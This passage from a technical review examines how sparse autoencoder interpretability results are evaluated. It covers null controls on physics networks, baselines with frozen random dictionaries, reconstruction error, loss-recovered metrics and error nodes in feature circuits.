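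The researchers then wrote down five predictions and trained PINNs on three new equations. All five predictions held, and 23 of 24 items passed. For Burgers' equation with a new starting condition, the probe's R² for the diffusion term was 0.99, against 0.15 for the null networks. The network's output could not explain the probe's result, since a cubic polynomial in position, time and the output reached only 0.36. The evidence for single latents was weaker. The best latent for the same term had a correlation of 0.68, against 0.52 for the null. For one term of another equation, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.66.

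PHYSSAE therefore supports the learning claim for the layer as a whole and, less strongly, for individual latents. It doesn't support the unit claim. When the researchers retrained the SAEs with new seeds, the closest one-to-one matching of decoder directions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.27, only slightly above the 0.255 for two random dictionaries. The latents' activity over space and time was much more reproducible, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.86 between best matches. The SAEs had enough freedom to produce similar activity patterns with different directions. About 170 latents were active at a typical point, more than the layer's 128 units, while most of the layer's variation occupied only about three to five dimensions.

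### The Particle Transformer

Neeraj and Sarkar (2026) used stricter tests on a particle physics network in *What does the Particle Transformer know about QCD?* High-energy proton collisions produce narrow sprays of particles called jets. The Particle Transformer takes the momenta and energies of the particles in a jet and predicts which of ten processes, such as the decay of a Higgs boson or a top quark, produced it. Its accuracy on simulated jets is 74.6%. It keeps a vector of 128 numbers for each particle and combines these vectors, near the end of the network, into one for the whole jet.

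Neeraj and Sarkar trained TopK SAEs on the particle vectors at two depths, halfway through the particle layers and after the last of them. They tested six combinations of dictionary size and sparsity, with three seeds each, and compared the results with two controls. One control was an untrained network with the same architecture. For the other, they shuffled each of the 128 coordinates of the trained network's activations separately across particles. This preserves each coordinate's distribution but stops the coordinates from varying together, so an SAE can learn little beyond single coordinates.

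The usual scores did not separate the trained network from the controls. SAEs left 0.6–6.5% of the variance unexplained for the trained network and 0.6–3.7% for the untrained one. Neeraj and Sarkar therefore fixed three tests before training these SAEs. To count as a learned feature, a latent had to pass all of them:

- *Causality.* Removing the latent's contribution must change the network's ten output scores by more than comparable changes do.
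- *Alignment.* The latent must track known physical quantities, such as a particle's share of the jet's momentum or the mass of the jet, better than latents from both controls that are active about as often.
- *Replication.* An SAE trained with another seed must contain a latent with a nearly identical decoder direction (cosine similarity above 0.9), and SAEs with the same settings must replicate more often on the trained network than on either control.

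#### A null that was too weak

The first version of the causal test compared each latent with 19 random isotropic directions, meaning that every direction in the 128-dimensional space was equally likely to be drawn. A latent with no special effect should beat all 19 about 5% of the time. In practice, between 9% and 63% of ordinary latents did.

The probable reason is that the network's activations vary much more along some directions than others, and its output depends on only some directions. Seventeen dimensions capture 99.99% of the variation in the final vector passed to the classifier. To simplify, suppose only 17 of 128 dimensions affected the output. A random direction would have on average 17/128, or 13%, of its squared length in those dimensions, so its effect would be only about a third as large as that of a direction lying entirely within them. SAE decoder directions tend to lie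 where the activations vary, so almost any latent could have a larger effect than the random directions, whether or not it represented anything.

The new version uses two nulls, and a latent must beat both. The first consists of random directions Σ^½ g, where g is a vector of independent random numbers and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, so the directions vary in the same way as the activations. The second consists of latents from the shuffled control that are active about as often as the latent being tested. Neeraj and Sarkar first checked the new test on latents from the controls. At a nominal 5% level, up to 9.5% of these passed when only the first null was used, but only 0.1–1.1% passed when both were used, so the new test is strict. They changed the test after seeing the original fail, but they logged and checked the change before looking at the trained network's new results.

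#### A clear difference between populations

These are the shares of latents that passed each test at the 5% level, before any correction for the number of tests:

| Test | Trained | Shuffled activations | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causality, halfway | 8.3% | 1.1% | 0.08% |
| Causality, last particle layer | 7.5% | 0.37% | 0.27% |
| Alignment, halfway | 4.8% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Alignment, last particle layer | 14.8% | 4.1% | 0.05% |

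At the last particle layer, trained latents passed the causal test about 20 times as often as latents from the shuffled control, and the gap with the untrained network was even larger. The average scores on Pythia could not show such differences.

The alignment figures also separate the effect of training from the effect of combining coordinates. Hardly any latents from the untrained network passed, so alignment with physics comes from training. In the shuffled control, 4.1% of latents passed, because single coordinates of the trained network already track some physics. SAE latents passed between three and four times as often as latents from the shuffled control.

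Halfway through the network, 21.9% of SAE latents from the shuffled control matched a latent from another seed, compared with 6.0% for the trained network. SAEs replicate easily when the best dictionary is close to a list of single coordinates, so agreement between seeds is not by itself evidence that the network has learned anything.

#### No single latent certified

At the last particle layer, 12,211 latents were active often enough to test. Of these, 917 passed the causal test, 259 of those also passed the alignment test, and 37 of those also had a match in another seed. Only 16 of the 37 came from settings that replicated more often than both controls.

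With 12,211 latents, some will pass by luck. Neeraj and Sarkar used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which aims to keep false positives to 5% of the latents accepted. It sorts the p-values and accepts the k smallest if the kth is at most 0.05 × k/12,211. With 4,999 random draws, the smallest possible p-value in the causal test is 1/5,000, so the correction can accept latents at that value only if at least 49 have it. Only 21 did, and higher p-values didn't meet the condition either. The alignment test came closer, with 93 latents at its smallest possible p-value when 98 were needed. After correction, no latent passed all three tests, whereas 58 had passed the original test with isotropic directions.

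The zero is partly due to the strictness of the causal test. The correction allows for 5% of latents, or about 610, passing by chance. At the rates in the two controls, fewer than 50 of the 12,211 would have passed, but 917 did. Most of those 917 therefore probably have a real effect, even though none can be confirmed individually under the correction. The alignment results leave more doubt about which latents are informative, since about 1,800 passed and about 500 would have passed at the shuffled control's rate.

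A more precise causal test would not have changed the outcome, because most of the remaining candidates failed to replicate across seeds. Even if every p-value at its minimum had been zero, at most one latent would have passed every test. Training on five times as many jets barely improved replication. Neeraj and Sarkar note that earlier work had found such differences between seeds in SAEs trained on language models.

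Uncertified latents can still give useful leads. The surviving candidate and many other latents respond to muons, although this version of the network receives no labels for particle types. Of the 112 latents best aligned with muon identity at the last particle layer, 94 fired at least three times as often on muons as on other particles with similar momentum rank and isolation. This is probably because the simulated energies reveal each particle's mass. When Neeraj and Sarkar recomputed the energies as if every particle had no mass, accuracy fell by 0.106. This confirmed that the network relies on the masses, whether or not any particular latent is one of its units.

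#### Erasing concepts and groups of latents

Neeraj and Sarkar also tested whole physical concepts without using an SAE. They used LEACE, which removes from a vector everything that a linear probe could use to predict a chosen quantity, while changing the vector as little as possible. Erasing all 108 known quantities from the jet vector removed 17 dimensions and lowered accuracy from 0.746 to 0.413. Erasing random 17-dimensional subspaces lowered accuracy to 0.699 on average. As a check, they erased the jet's direction around the beam, which should not matter for classification, and this lowered accuracy no more than a random erasure did.

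The network therefore depends heavily on information related to the known quantities. This does not show that it represents each of them as a separate variable, because erasing any information that distinguishes the ten classes would hurt performance more than erasing a random subspace. Another experiment suggests it may not. If one particle splits into two that travel in exactly the same direction, the jet's mass stays the same but its particle count rises by one. The split changed the true mass by about 0.0001 standard deviations, but it changed the linear readout of mass from the jet vector by 0.066 standard deviations, as much as one extra particle changes the standardized particle count. The readout follows mass well on ordinary jets, but it also depends on the number of particles.

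Finally, the researchers removed whole groups of latents at the last particle layer. Removing all the latents aligned with jet mass lowered accuracy by 0.039 to 0.091, depending on the dictionary and seed. Removing random groups with the same number of latents and similar total activation strength lowered it by only 0.005 to 0.017. The effect appeared in all three dictionaries and all three seeds, although at most 15% of the latents in any replicated group had a close match in the corresponding group from another seed. In most cases, the groups still covered overlapping subspaces. For the Particle Transformer, the evidence supports a claim about a subspace related to jet mass, but does not identify any latent within it as the network's own unit.

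## Random dictionaries fitted to trained models

Comparing trained and untrained networks shows how much a score depends on what the network has learned. Researchers can test how much it depends on what the SAE has learned by using the same trained network and freezing part of the SAE at random values. If an SAE with random decoder directions scores as well as an ordinary one, a high score is no evidence for the unit claim (that the ordinary SAE's latents are the network's own variables).

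### A precedent from image recognition

Computer vision researchers once used dictionary learning to prepare images for classifiers. Sparse coding worked better than simpler methods such as clustering, but it was unclear whether it learned better dictionaries or just made better use of them. Coates and Ng (2011), in *The Importance of Encoding Versus Training with Sparse Coding and Vector Quantization*, separated learning a dictionary from using it. They built dictionaries in several ways and combined each with several encoders, which turn a piece of an image into a list of values. They then trained the same kind of linear classifier on the results.

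Two of the dictionaries required no learning. One contained pieces sampled at random from the training images, and the other contained random numbers. With sparse coding as the encoder, the classifiers had these accuracies on three standard image collections:

| Dictionary | CIFAR-10 | NORB | Caltech 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 74.0% | 93.8% | 67.2% |
| Sampled pieces | 76.6% | 95.0% | 72.6% |
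| Learned by sparse coding | 78.5% | 94.1% | 72.6% |

Changing the encoder could matter more than changing the dictionary. On CIFAR-10, a dictionary learned by a method close to clustering gave 71.4% accuracy with that method's own encoder and 78.7% with sparse coding. Even a fixed threshold, much like the encoder of an SAE, gave 78.1% with a dictionary of sampled pieces. Coates and Ng concluded that a dictionary only has to cover the space of inputs roughly, so that a few entries lie near any input. They expected learning the dictionary to matter more when it is small. In the same year, *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning* (Saxe et al., 2011) attributed a surprising share of some image classifiers' performance to their architecture alone.

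The sampled pieces still had the statistics of real images, and purely random numbers did clearly worse on two of the three collections. Sparse coding could still be a good tool for classification, since a classifier only needs useful inputs, but the result meant that its accuracy was not proof that the learned entries were the true components of images.

### Three partly random autoencoders

Korznikov and colleagues followed their synthetic experiment with a similar test on language models. Training normally changes both an SAE's encoder and its decoder, which start at random values. The researchers trained three baselines that restrict one or the other:

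- *Frozen decoder.* The decoder directions stay at their random starting values. Training can change only which of these directions the encoder uses for each input, and how strongly.
- *Frozen encoder.* The encoder weights stay random, so each latent responds to an arbitrary projection of the activations. Training sets the threshold above which the latent is active, and its decoder direction.
- *Soft-frozen decoder.* Everything can change, but only within limits. After each training step, the algorithm pulls back any decoder direction whose cosine similarity with its starting value has fallen below 0.8.

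They applied these to layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, and to layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, which has 32. Each SAE had 32 latents per activation dimension, or 73,728 for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama, and was trained on 500 million tokens of web text. The baselines and the ordinary SAEs used the same hyperparameters and data order.

The researchers drew the random values either isotropically or with the covariance of real activations. The main comparisons use whichever worked better in each case, which was matching the covariance for the frozen decoder and drawing isotropically for the other two. The frozen decoder in those comparisons therefore contains some information about the network, much as Coates and Ng's sampled pieces contained information about images.

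### Trained and frozen scores

These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with an L0 of 160. Each entry gives the mean and standard deviation over three seeds.

| | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing (RAVEL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 ± 0.001 | 0.721 ± 0.026 | 0.849 ± 0.025 | 0.720 ± 0.049 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 ± 0.001 | 0.659 ± 0.035 | 0.723 ± 0.031 | 0.728 ± 0.038 |
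| Frozen decoder | 0.570 ± 0.004 | 0.692 ± 0.014 | 0.797 ± 0.014 | 0.554 ± 0.028 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 ± 0.004 | 0.638 ± 0.013 | 0.731 ± 0.013 | 0.641 ± 0.027 |

The auto-interpretability scores come from a single run, with 200 random latents from each SAE. The fully trained SAE averaged 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88. The soft-frozen SAEs also explained about as much variance as a fully trained ReLU SAE, an older type.

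Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs. In their abstract, the baselines score 0.69 on probing and 0.73 on editing, against 0.72 on both for the trained SAE, but the probing score comes from the frozen decoder and the editing score from the soft-frozen decoder. Neither baseline matched the trained SAE on both tasks. The frozen decoder scored 0.55 on editing, and the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.06 lower than the trained SAE on probing with one latent and 0.13 lower with five.

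The paper's significance tests also favour the trained SAEs more than its conclusion suggests. Each measure has 30 comparisons, counting both ways of drawing the random values, two types of SAE and three layers. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 for explained variance, in 21 for probing with one latent and in 20 for editing. The soft-frozen decoder was the hardest baseline to beat. Trained SAEs significantly outperformed it in two of six comparisons for probing and in none of six for editing.

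With only three seeds, failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none. For example, the gap between 0.721 and 0.692 on probing is not significant, but at these standard deviations a gap would have to be about 0.04 to be significant. Part of a gap this small may also come from noise in the test itself. Chanin found such noise by rerunning tests on a single SAE.

### Where each scale starts

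A difference of 0.03 or 0.1 is hard to interpret unless we know what an SAE that had learned nothing would score. That score is well above zero for every measure in the table.

Korznikov and colleagues do not calculate a floor for explained variance, but a rough estimate is possible. Suppose a dictionary consists of 73,728 isotropic random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. For any activation vector, measured from the average activation, the 160 directions that best match it have an average squared cosine of about 0.0043 with it, so their squared cosines add up to S ≈ 0.69. The sum of these directions, each weighted by its cosine, points partly along the vector and partly in unrelated directions. At the best overall scale, which is the only thing that has to be trained, this weighted sum explains S/(1 + S), or about 41%, of the vector's squared length.

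The same estimate for Llama-3-8B is about 30%. BatchTopK SAEs with isotropic frozen decoders explained 43% and 40% of the variance on Gemma's two layers and 27% on Llama, so they reconstruct about as well as an untrained dictionary and encoder. The fully trained SAEs explained 81–89%. Reconstruction therefore separates trained SAEs from random ones, but the synthetic experiments showed that it doesn't establish whether the learned directions are correct.

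With one latent, the trained SAE scores 0.22 above the 0.5 expected from guessing on the probing tasks. The frozen decoder keeps 87% of that margin, the soft-frozen decoder 72% and the frozen encoder 62%. The frozen encoder's result is the most damaging for the test, because it shows that choosing the best of 73,728 arbitrary projections for each concept is enough to get more than half of the trained SAE's margin. Korznikov and colleagues also say that the size of a dictionary can inflate probing scores.

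They also use the test with five latents to answer the objection that latents might represent concepts in small groups rather than one by one. The best baseline fell short of the trained SAE by only 3–8% of the SAE's score, which they take as evidence against this weaker claim too. But the shortfall is 7–18% of the SAE's margin over guessing. On layer 19 of Gemma, the error rate was 10% with the trained BatchTopK SAE and 17% with the best baseline.

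Scores for causal editing also start at about 0.5, because an edit that does nothing fails to change the target fact but preserves all the others. The trained SAEs scored 0.51 on layer 19 of Gemma and 0.53 on Llama, so editing barely worked there for any SAE, and a tie with the baselines is uninformative. The test could have shown a clear difference only on layer 12 of Gemma. The frozen decoder kept about a quarter of the trained SAE's margin above 0.5 on that layer, the frozen encoder kept about two-thirds, and the soft-frozen decoder kept all of it.

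### What a free encoder can learn

An auto-interpretability score depends only on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. Freezing the decoder restricts the vector that a latent adds to the reconstruction, but the encoder still trains on real activations and can learn to activate the latent in recognisable contexts. Korznikov and colleagues found one baseline latent for expressions about future events and deadlines and another for words describing kindness. Those labels can be accurate even if the decoder directions are close to random.

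Freezing the encoder removes this freedom, and the scores fall. Only about 30% of the latents in the BatchTopK version scored above 0.7, so their average was at most 0.79, compared with 0.90 for the trained SAE. Cunningham and colleagues used a similar baseline of random directions, and their learned latents outscored it even when the test used only randomly chosen text. The score is therefore sensitive to learning in the encoder but not in the decoder.

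High scores for the soft-frozen SAE are compatible with the structure claim, which is about when latents are active. But they are a problem for anyone who uses the same score to justify steering a model, because steering adds the decoder direction to the activations.

### Lazy training and the 37-degree limit

The soft-frozen decoder is the most important baseline because it was the only one that tied with the trained SAE on editing. Korznikov and colleagues designed it to test a hypothesis they call lazy training, after a regime in which a neural network reduces its loss while its weights hardly move. They had noticed that a JumpReLU SAE explained 80% of the variance after the first 5% of training, against 86% at the end, while most of its decoder directions were still close to where they started. After 10% of training, the cosine similarities between the decoder directions and their starting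 values were concentrated near 0.8. They suggested that SAEs may reconstruct well mainly by making small adjustments to random directions, without discovering new ones.

The paper argues that a soft-frozen decoder is very unlikely to align with meaningful features beyond what its starting values provide by chance. It calculates the probability that a given feature direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with any of the 73,728 starting directions. In 2,304 dimensions, that probability is below 10⁻³¹⁵.

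The calculation rules out full alignment, but a simple geometric analysis shows that it leaves room for a great deal of partial alignment. A cosine of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees. If s is a latent's starting direction and u is any direction perpendicular to it, the latent can move to

d = 0.8s + 0.6u

A vector in a soft-frozen decoder can have length one and a cosine similarity of 0.6 with u, a direction that training can choose freely. Nearly every feature is almost perpendicular to a given random starting direction. By chance, the typical similarity between a feature and a starting direction is about 0.02, and the highest among all 73,728 is only about 0.09. An overlap of 0.6 is far higher, so a soft-frozen decoder may contain much that it learned.

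The researchers also tried stricter limits for BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma. The table adds the largest overlap each limit allows with a perpendicular direction. The last row shows the isotropic frozen decoder.

| Minimum cosine with start | Largest angle | Largest overlap | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | – | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
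| 0.80 | 37° | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 26° | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 18° | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0° | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

Korznikov and colleagues emphasise that probing and editing results change little between limits of 0.80 and 0.95. But even 0.95, the strictest limit, allows an overlap of 0.31 and lets each direction turn by up to 18 degrees. That freedom closes about 60% of the gap in explained variance between the frozen decoder and the trained SAE, and about three-quarters of the gap in editing. Probing shows no such pattern, which is expected because it involves only the encoder.

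Partial alignment can't be the whole explanation either. A latent with an overlap of 0.6 explains at most 0.6², or 36%, of its feature by itself, and it also adds an unwanted component along its random starting direction. To explain 79% of the variance, the latents must partly cancel one another's unwanted components. This fits the researchers' hypothesis that the encoder learns to combine nearly fixed directions.

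The paper does not report which way the directions turned. They may have turned towards individual features, or only towards the part of the space where activations vary most, which would improve reconstruction without representing any particular concept. Since all the SAEs started from the same values, someone could subtract the starting direction from each soft-frozen direction and compare the remainder with the same latent in the fully trained SAE. Until then, the tie on editing shows that the test doesn't require accurate directions, but not that random ones are enough.

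#### Do ordinary SAEs stay near their start?

The evidence for lazy training covers the first tenth of one training run. In the closest published follow-up, *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, Noël (2026) trained TopK SAEs on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B with free and soft-frozen decoders. By the end of training, the free decoder's directions had a median cosine similarity of 0.23 with their starting values (an angle of about 77 degrees). Noël used 12 million tokens, fewer than Korznikov and colleagues' SAE had seen after a tenth of its training. The two results don't contradict each other, because the type of SAE, the text and the training settings all differed. But Noël's result shows that ordinary SAEs don't have to stay near their starting values.

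A dictionary's initialization can still influence where training ends. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) measured the distance between dictionaries from different runs. For ordinary TopK SAEs on a vision model, the distance was 0.433 with random starts and 0.068 when all runs started from the same cluster centres in the data. On Pythia-160M, it fell from 0.200 to 0.112. This can happen without lazy training, because two runs with the same start could both move far from it and still end with similar dictionaries.

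### From the scores to the directions

Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a critique of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". Two dictionaries can tie on a test even if one is correct and the other is mostly random. A tie on probing or auto-interpretability therefore removes a reason to believe that the trained directions are the network's own, but it isn't evidence that they are arbitrary. The researchers recommend training all three baselines alongside any new type of SAE and reporting the gap on each measure separately. The gap would show what training the restricted part has added, which is easier to interpret than an absolute score.

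Other tests do show differences. Noël deleted single latents, measured how much the model's next-token predictions changed, and divided by the size of the deleted vector. On this measure, latents from the trained SAE had about 2.1 times the effect of those from an untrained random dictionary, but only 1.2 times the effect of soft-frozen ones. Noël infers that most of the trained SAE's advantage comes from its encoder. In a matched comparison, the trained SAE's latents had 1.11 times the effect of those with a decoder soft-frozen at 0.80 (95% interval 0.98–1.27, which includes no difference) and 1.36 times the effect of those with one soft-frozen at 0.90 (1.24–1.58). The larger advantage over the stricter baseline is consistent with the geometric analysis, in which the looser limit lets the decoder learn more. However, the usual procedure measures each latent on the tokens where it is most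 active, and those tokens differ between dictionaries. This weakness in the ratios is the main subject of Noël's paper.

Li (2026) found a much sharper difference in two image-processing networks, reported in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*. Li deleted a latent from one SAE, deleted its closest match from a second SAE with a different seed, and compared the two changes in the network's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change. Between trained SAEs, 12–70% of pairs passed, depending on the network, layer and SAE width. When the second SAE had a frozen random decoder, no pairs passed, although such SAEs reconstructed fairly well. In one setting, they left 14% of the variance unexplained, compared with 10% for trained SAEs, but used 929 active latents instead of 223.

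Geometry almost guarantees the zero. At the layer where the deletion takes place, two contributions can be this similar only if their directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.87, and no direction in a random dictionary comes that close to a given latent. It is more informative that many trained pairs passed. Soft-frozen SAEs with different starts would probably fail too, because even if two of their latents turned as far as possible towards the same feature, their cosine similarity would be only about 0.36. Agreement between independent training runs can therefore provide evidence about decoder directions that auto-interpretability and probing scores cannot.

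## What the reconstructions leave out

An SAE's reconstruction x̂ never matches the activation vector x exactly. The SAE error, x − x̂, contained up to 35% of the variance for Claude 3 Sonnet. Scores for individual latents don't measure this error, but the network's later layers use all of x.

The error matters most for the mechanism claim, which requires a nearly complete description of how the network computes. If a model predicts text much worse from x̂ than from x, the latents leave out something that the later layers use. The latents can still be correct. An SAE that had found 90 of a network's 100 features perfectly would still have an error, made up of the other ten. A small error also does not show that the latents are correct, since SAEs on synthetic data reconstructed fairly well while missing most of the features.

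### Loss recovered and equivalent compute

Researchers test how much the error affects a language model's output by replacing one layer's activations with the reconstruction and letting the remaining layers finish the computation. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) treats the result as a separate model that serves as a proxy for the original. The latents describe everything that passes through the proxy at that layer, so the remaining question is how closely the proxy resembles the original.

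The usual comparison uses the models' loss, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability given to the token that actually came next. Its unit is the nat. Loss recovered compares the proxy's loss with the loss after deleting the layer's activations:

loss recovered = (L_deleted − L_SAE) / (L_deleted − L_clean)

Suppose the loss is 3.0 normally, 12.0 when the activations are deleted and 3.27 when the reconstruction replaces them. The loss recovered is 8.73/9.0, or 97%, but the remaining increase of 0.27 nats is large. It multiplies the geometric mean probability of the correct token by e^−0.27, or 0.76. The damage may also be uneven. The average increase would be the same if 90% of predictions were unaffected and the other 10% each lost 2.7 nats, which makes the correct token about 15 times less likely.

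The score is high because setting the residual stream to zero removes everything the earlier layers have computed. In the example, the model then does worse than guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens, which would give a loss of 10.8. Almost any rough reconstruction looks good by comparison. *SharedSAE* (2026) uses a stricter baseline, replacing the activations with their average vector instead of zeros. If that gave a loss of 7.0 in the example, the same SAE would score 93%. Shi and colleagues warn that scores with different baselines should be interpreted separately. Even so, *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) describes values close to 1.0 as a sign of near-lossless reconstruction.

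Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, proposed a more natural unit, the amount of compute needed to train a model with the proxy's loss. This can be estimated because a language model's loss falls predictably as training compute increases. If the loss fell in proportion to C^−0.05, where C is the compute, a rise from 3.0 to 3.27 would correspond to training with 18% of the original compute.

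Gao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations five-sixths of the way through the network. Its reconstructions recovered 98.2% of the loss, measured against a baseline that replaces the activations with zeros. But GPT-4 running on the reconstructions was only as good as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Few later papers convert loss to compute in this way, so there are few if any comparable figures for newer models. The conversion also relies on average loss, so it does not show that GPT-4 running on the reconstructions has the same strengths and weaknesses as a smaller model.

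Both measures depend only on the probability given to the token that came next. Suppose both models give that token 30%, but each puts the other 70% on a different wrong token. Their loss is the same, although their predictions differ greatly. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the two models' probabilities for every possible token, detects the difference.

### Errors compared with random changes

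Any change to a model's activations is likely to do some harm, so in 2024 Wes Gurnee tested whether SAE errors do more harm to GPT-2 small than random errors of the same size. For comparison, he moved each activation in a random direction, exactly as far as the reconstruction was from the original. In the residual stream, the reconstructions changed the model's predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random changes did, measured by KL divergence. This suggested that SAEs systematically lose information the network needs, and that lowering the average error might not fix this.

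*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) reproduced the result but traced much of it to the choice of random directions. Gurnee had drawn them isotropically, which made the baseline too weak, as in the first causal test on the Particle Transformer. Lee and Heimersheim instead used the difference between two other real activations, or between two random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real ones. If activations are sums of feature directions, such a difference is also a sum of feature directions, some with negative weights.

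With these baselines, SAE errors no longer looked unusually harmful. At layer 6, they had almost the same effect as the covariance-matched changes. The comparison varied considerably between layers, for reasons that remain unclear. An earlier baseline had made random changes look too harmful because it moved from the original activation towards another one, which also subtracts part of the original activation and so has a large effect by itself.

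The correction removes the evidence that SAE errors are especially damaging, but the errors still affect the output about as much as a realistic change of the same size in what the network represents.

A related experiment suggests that even a complete list of latents might leave something out. Small changes to a real activation hardly affect GPT-2's output, so each real activation sits on a kind of plateau. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) built artificial activations from statistically realistic combinations of SAE latents, and these lacked the plateaus. The paper concludes that real activations are not simply "bags of SAE latents". The network may also depend on relationships between latents that the artificial combinations did not reproduce.

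### Missing features and other structure

*Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders* (Anders and Bloom, 2024) lists several possible reasons for the reconstruction error: poor training, too few active latents, dense information that an SAE has trouble learning, and mistaken assumptions about how networks represent features. A wider dictionary should help if the SAE has not found some features yet, but much less if the activations contain structure that a sparse sum of fixed directions cannot express.

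Gao and colleagues found that the reconstruction error fell with dictionary size but seemed to approach a floor above zero. Their fitted formula for GPT-4 puts this floor at about 20% of the variance with 32 active latents and 18% with 128. They suggested that the activations might contain something like unstructured noise. According to Shi and colleagues, a tenfold increase in dictionary size would reduce the error on pure Gaussian noise by only about 9%, compared with about 45% for the reducible error on GPT-2 small. A noise-like component could therefore look like a floor over the range of sizes tested so far.

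#### Predicting the error

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined the error itself. Their method uses the fact that a missing feature leaves a predictable error. Suppose x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂, where the two directions are perpendicular and have length one, and the SAE has found only the first feature. The error is then

f₂d₂ = (d₂ · x)d₂

This is a linear function of x, so a linear regression from activations to errors can predict it perfectly. Errors that depend on which latents switch on would be harder to predict.

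Engels and colleagues fitted such regressions to public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, using 150,000 activations, and tested them on another 97,000. The regressions predicted the error with an R² of 0.15 to 0.72, depending on the SAE, and predicted its squared length better, with an R² of 0.70 to 0.95. Engels and colleagues summarise the first result as predicting about half of the error, but Shi and colleagues point out that this R² is an average over coordinates, which may differ from the share of the total error explained.

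The effect of dictionary size is more informative. In the middle layers, when L0 stayed fixed, the predictable part of the error shrank as the dictionary grew, while the unpredictable part stayed roughly constant. This is what one would expect if wider SAEs find more of the missing features but can't capture some other structure. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the researchers fitted the unexplained share of the variance as

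0.186 + 2.708 n^−0.317

where n is the number of latents. The formula gives 31% for 16,000 latents and 22% for a million, and never falls below 18.6%. Larger SAEs also tended to have trouble with the same tokens as smaller ones.

Some of the predictable error would remain even with an enormous dictionary, because the fitted floor lies above the unpredictable part. Engels and colleagues suggest that SAEs may have difficulty learning some subspaces. Some of the predictable error also comes from reconstructions being about 10% too short. If that explained all of it, the predicted error would point in the same direction as x, but their cosine similarity was only about 0.5.

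To see whether the two parts differ in kind, the researchers trained a new SAE on each and found only small differences. The SAE for the unpredictable part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the predictable part, and its latents scored about five percentage points lower on auto-interpretability. Restoring either part to the reconstruction lowered the model's loss roughly in proportion to that part's size, so leaving out the unpredictable part does hurt the model's performance.

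Engels and colleagues also tried a better encoder, keeping the dictionary but using a greedy search to choose the active latents. This reduced the total unexplained variance by 3–5% but hardly changed the unpredictable part.

Some of the missing features can be learned, however. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained SAEs for Gemma-2-9B specifically on clinical text. Their errors on such text were smaller and less linearly predictable than those of general-purpose SAEs, apparently because the specialised SAEs had learned clinical features that the others missed.

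#### Size and importance

The size of a reconstruction error does not reliably indicate how much it matters. *DLM-Scope* (2026), which studied language models that generate text by diffusion, found that differences in explained variance need not produce proportional differences in behaviour. *ScopeSAE* (2026) divided each error into a part along the gradient of the loss, the direction in which the loss changes fastest, and a part perpendicular to it. Restoring the first part steadily improved the model's predictions, while restoring the second made them worse, even though it brought the reconstruction closer to the original activation.

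Shi and colleagues describe an even larger mismatch, reported by Gurnee and colleagues (2026). For each of many concepts, Gurnee's team isolated a component of the concept's vector, built from directions that influence which words the model will produce. This component typically contained only 6–7% of the vector's variance. In a task where the model had to name a member of a category, swapping in another concept's component put that concept among the top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the team swapped the remainder, which held over 90% of the variance. An SAE could therefore reconstruct the vector well but lose the small component, and with it most of what matters for this task. The experiment did not test whether SAEs lose this component, and there is no known replication of the result.

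### Error nodes in feature circuits

A circuit is a part of a network that carries out a particular task. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, built circuits from SAE latents and dealt with the error by including it. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M, and wrote each activation as

x = x̂ + ε

where ε is the SAE error on that particular input. Since ε restores whatever the SAE lost, the model's output does not change. The researchers could then treat the model as a graph whose nodes are latents and errors. The errors accounted for 1–15% of the variance.

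One of their tasks was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject. They compared prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", using a metric m, the model's preference for one verb form over the other. A node's effect is the change in m when the node takes its value from the other prompt. The researchers estimated these effects from gradients and kept the nodes with the largest. To test the resulting circuit C, they set all other nodes to their average values and calculated

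faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here M is the full model and ∅ is the model with every node set to its average. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit reproduces the model's average preference, and 0 means it does no better than ∅.

Fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the preference, while circuits made of neurons needed about 1,500 to explain half. The comparison is unfair to the neuron circuits, because each error node is a whole vector of 512 numbers and can carry anything the SAE missed. When Marks and colleagues removed the residual-stream error nodes, it severely hurt the model's performance, and adding more latents could not fully restore it. Removing the error nodes for attention and MLP layers did less damage. A plausible explanation is that a residual-stream SAE must reproduce the combined output of all earlier layers, and its errors can accumulate from one layer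 to the next.

The latents also carried information that the model needed, though not all of it. Removing only a few latent nodes from the full model eliminated its performance on the task, even with all the error nodes left in place.

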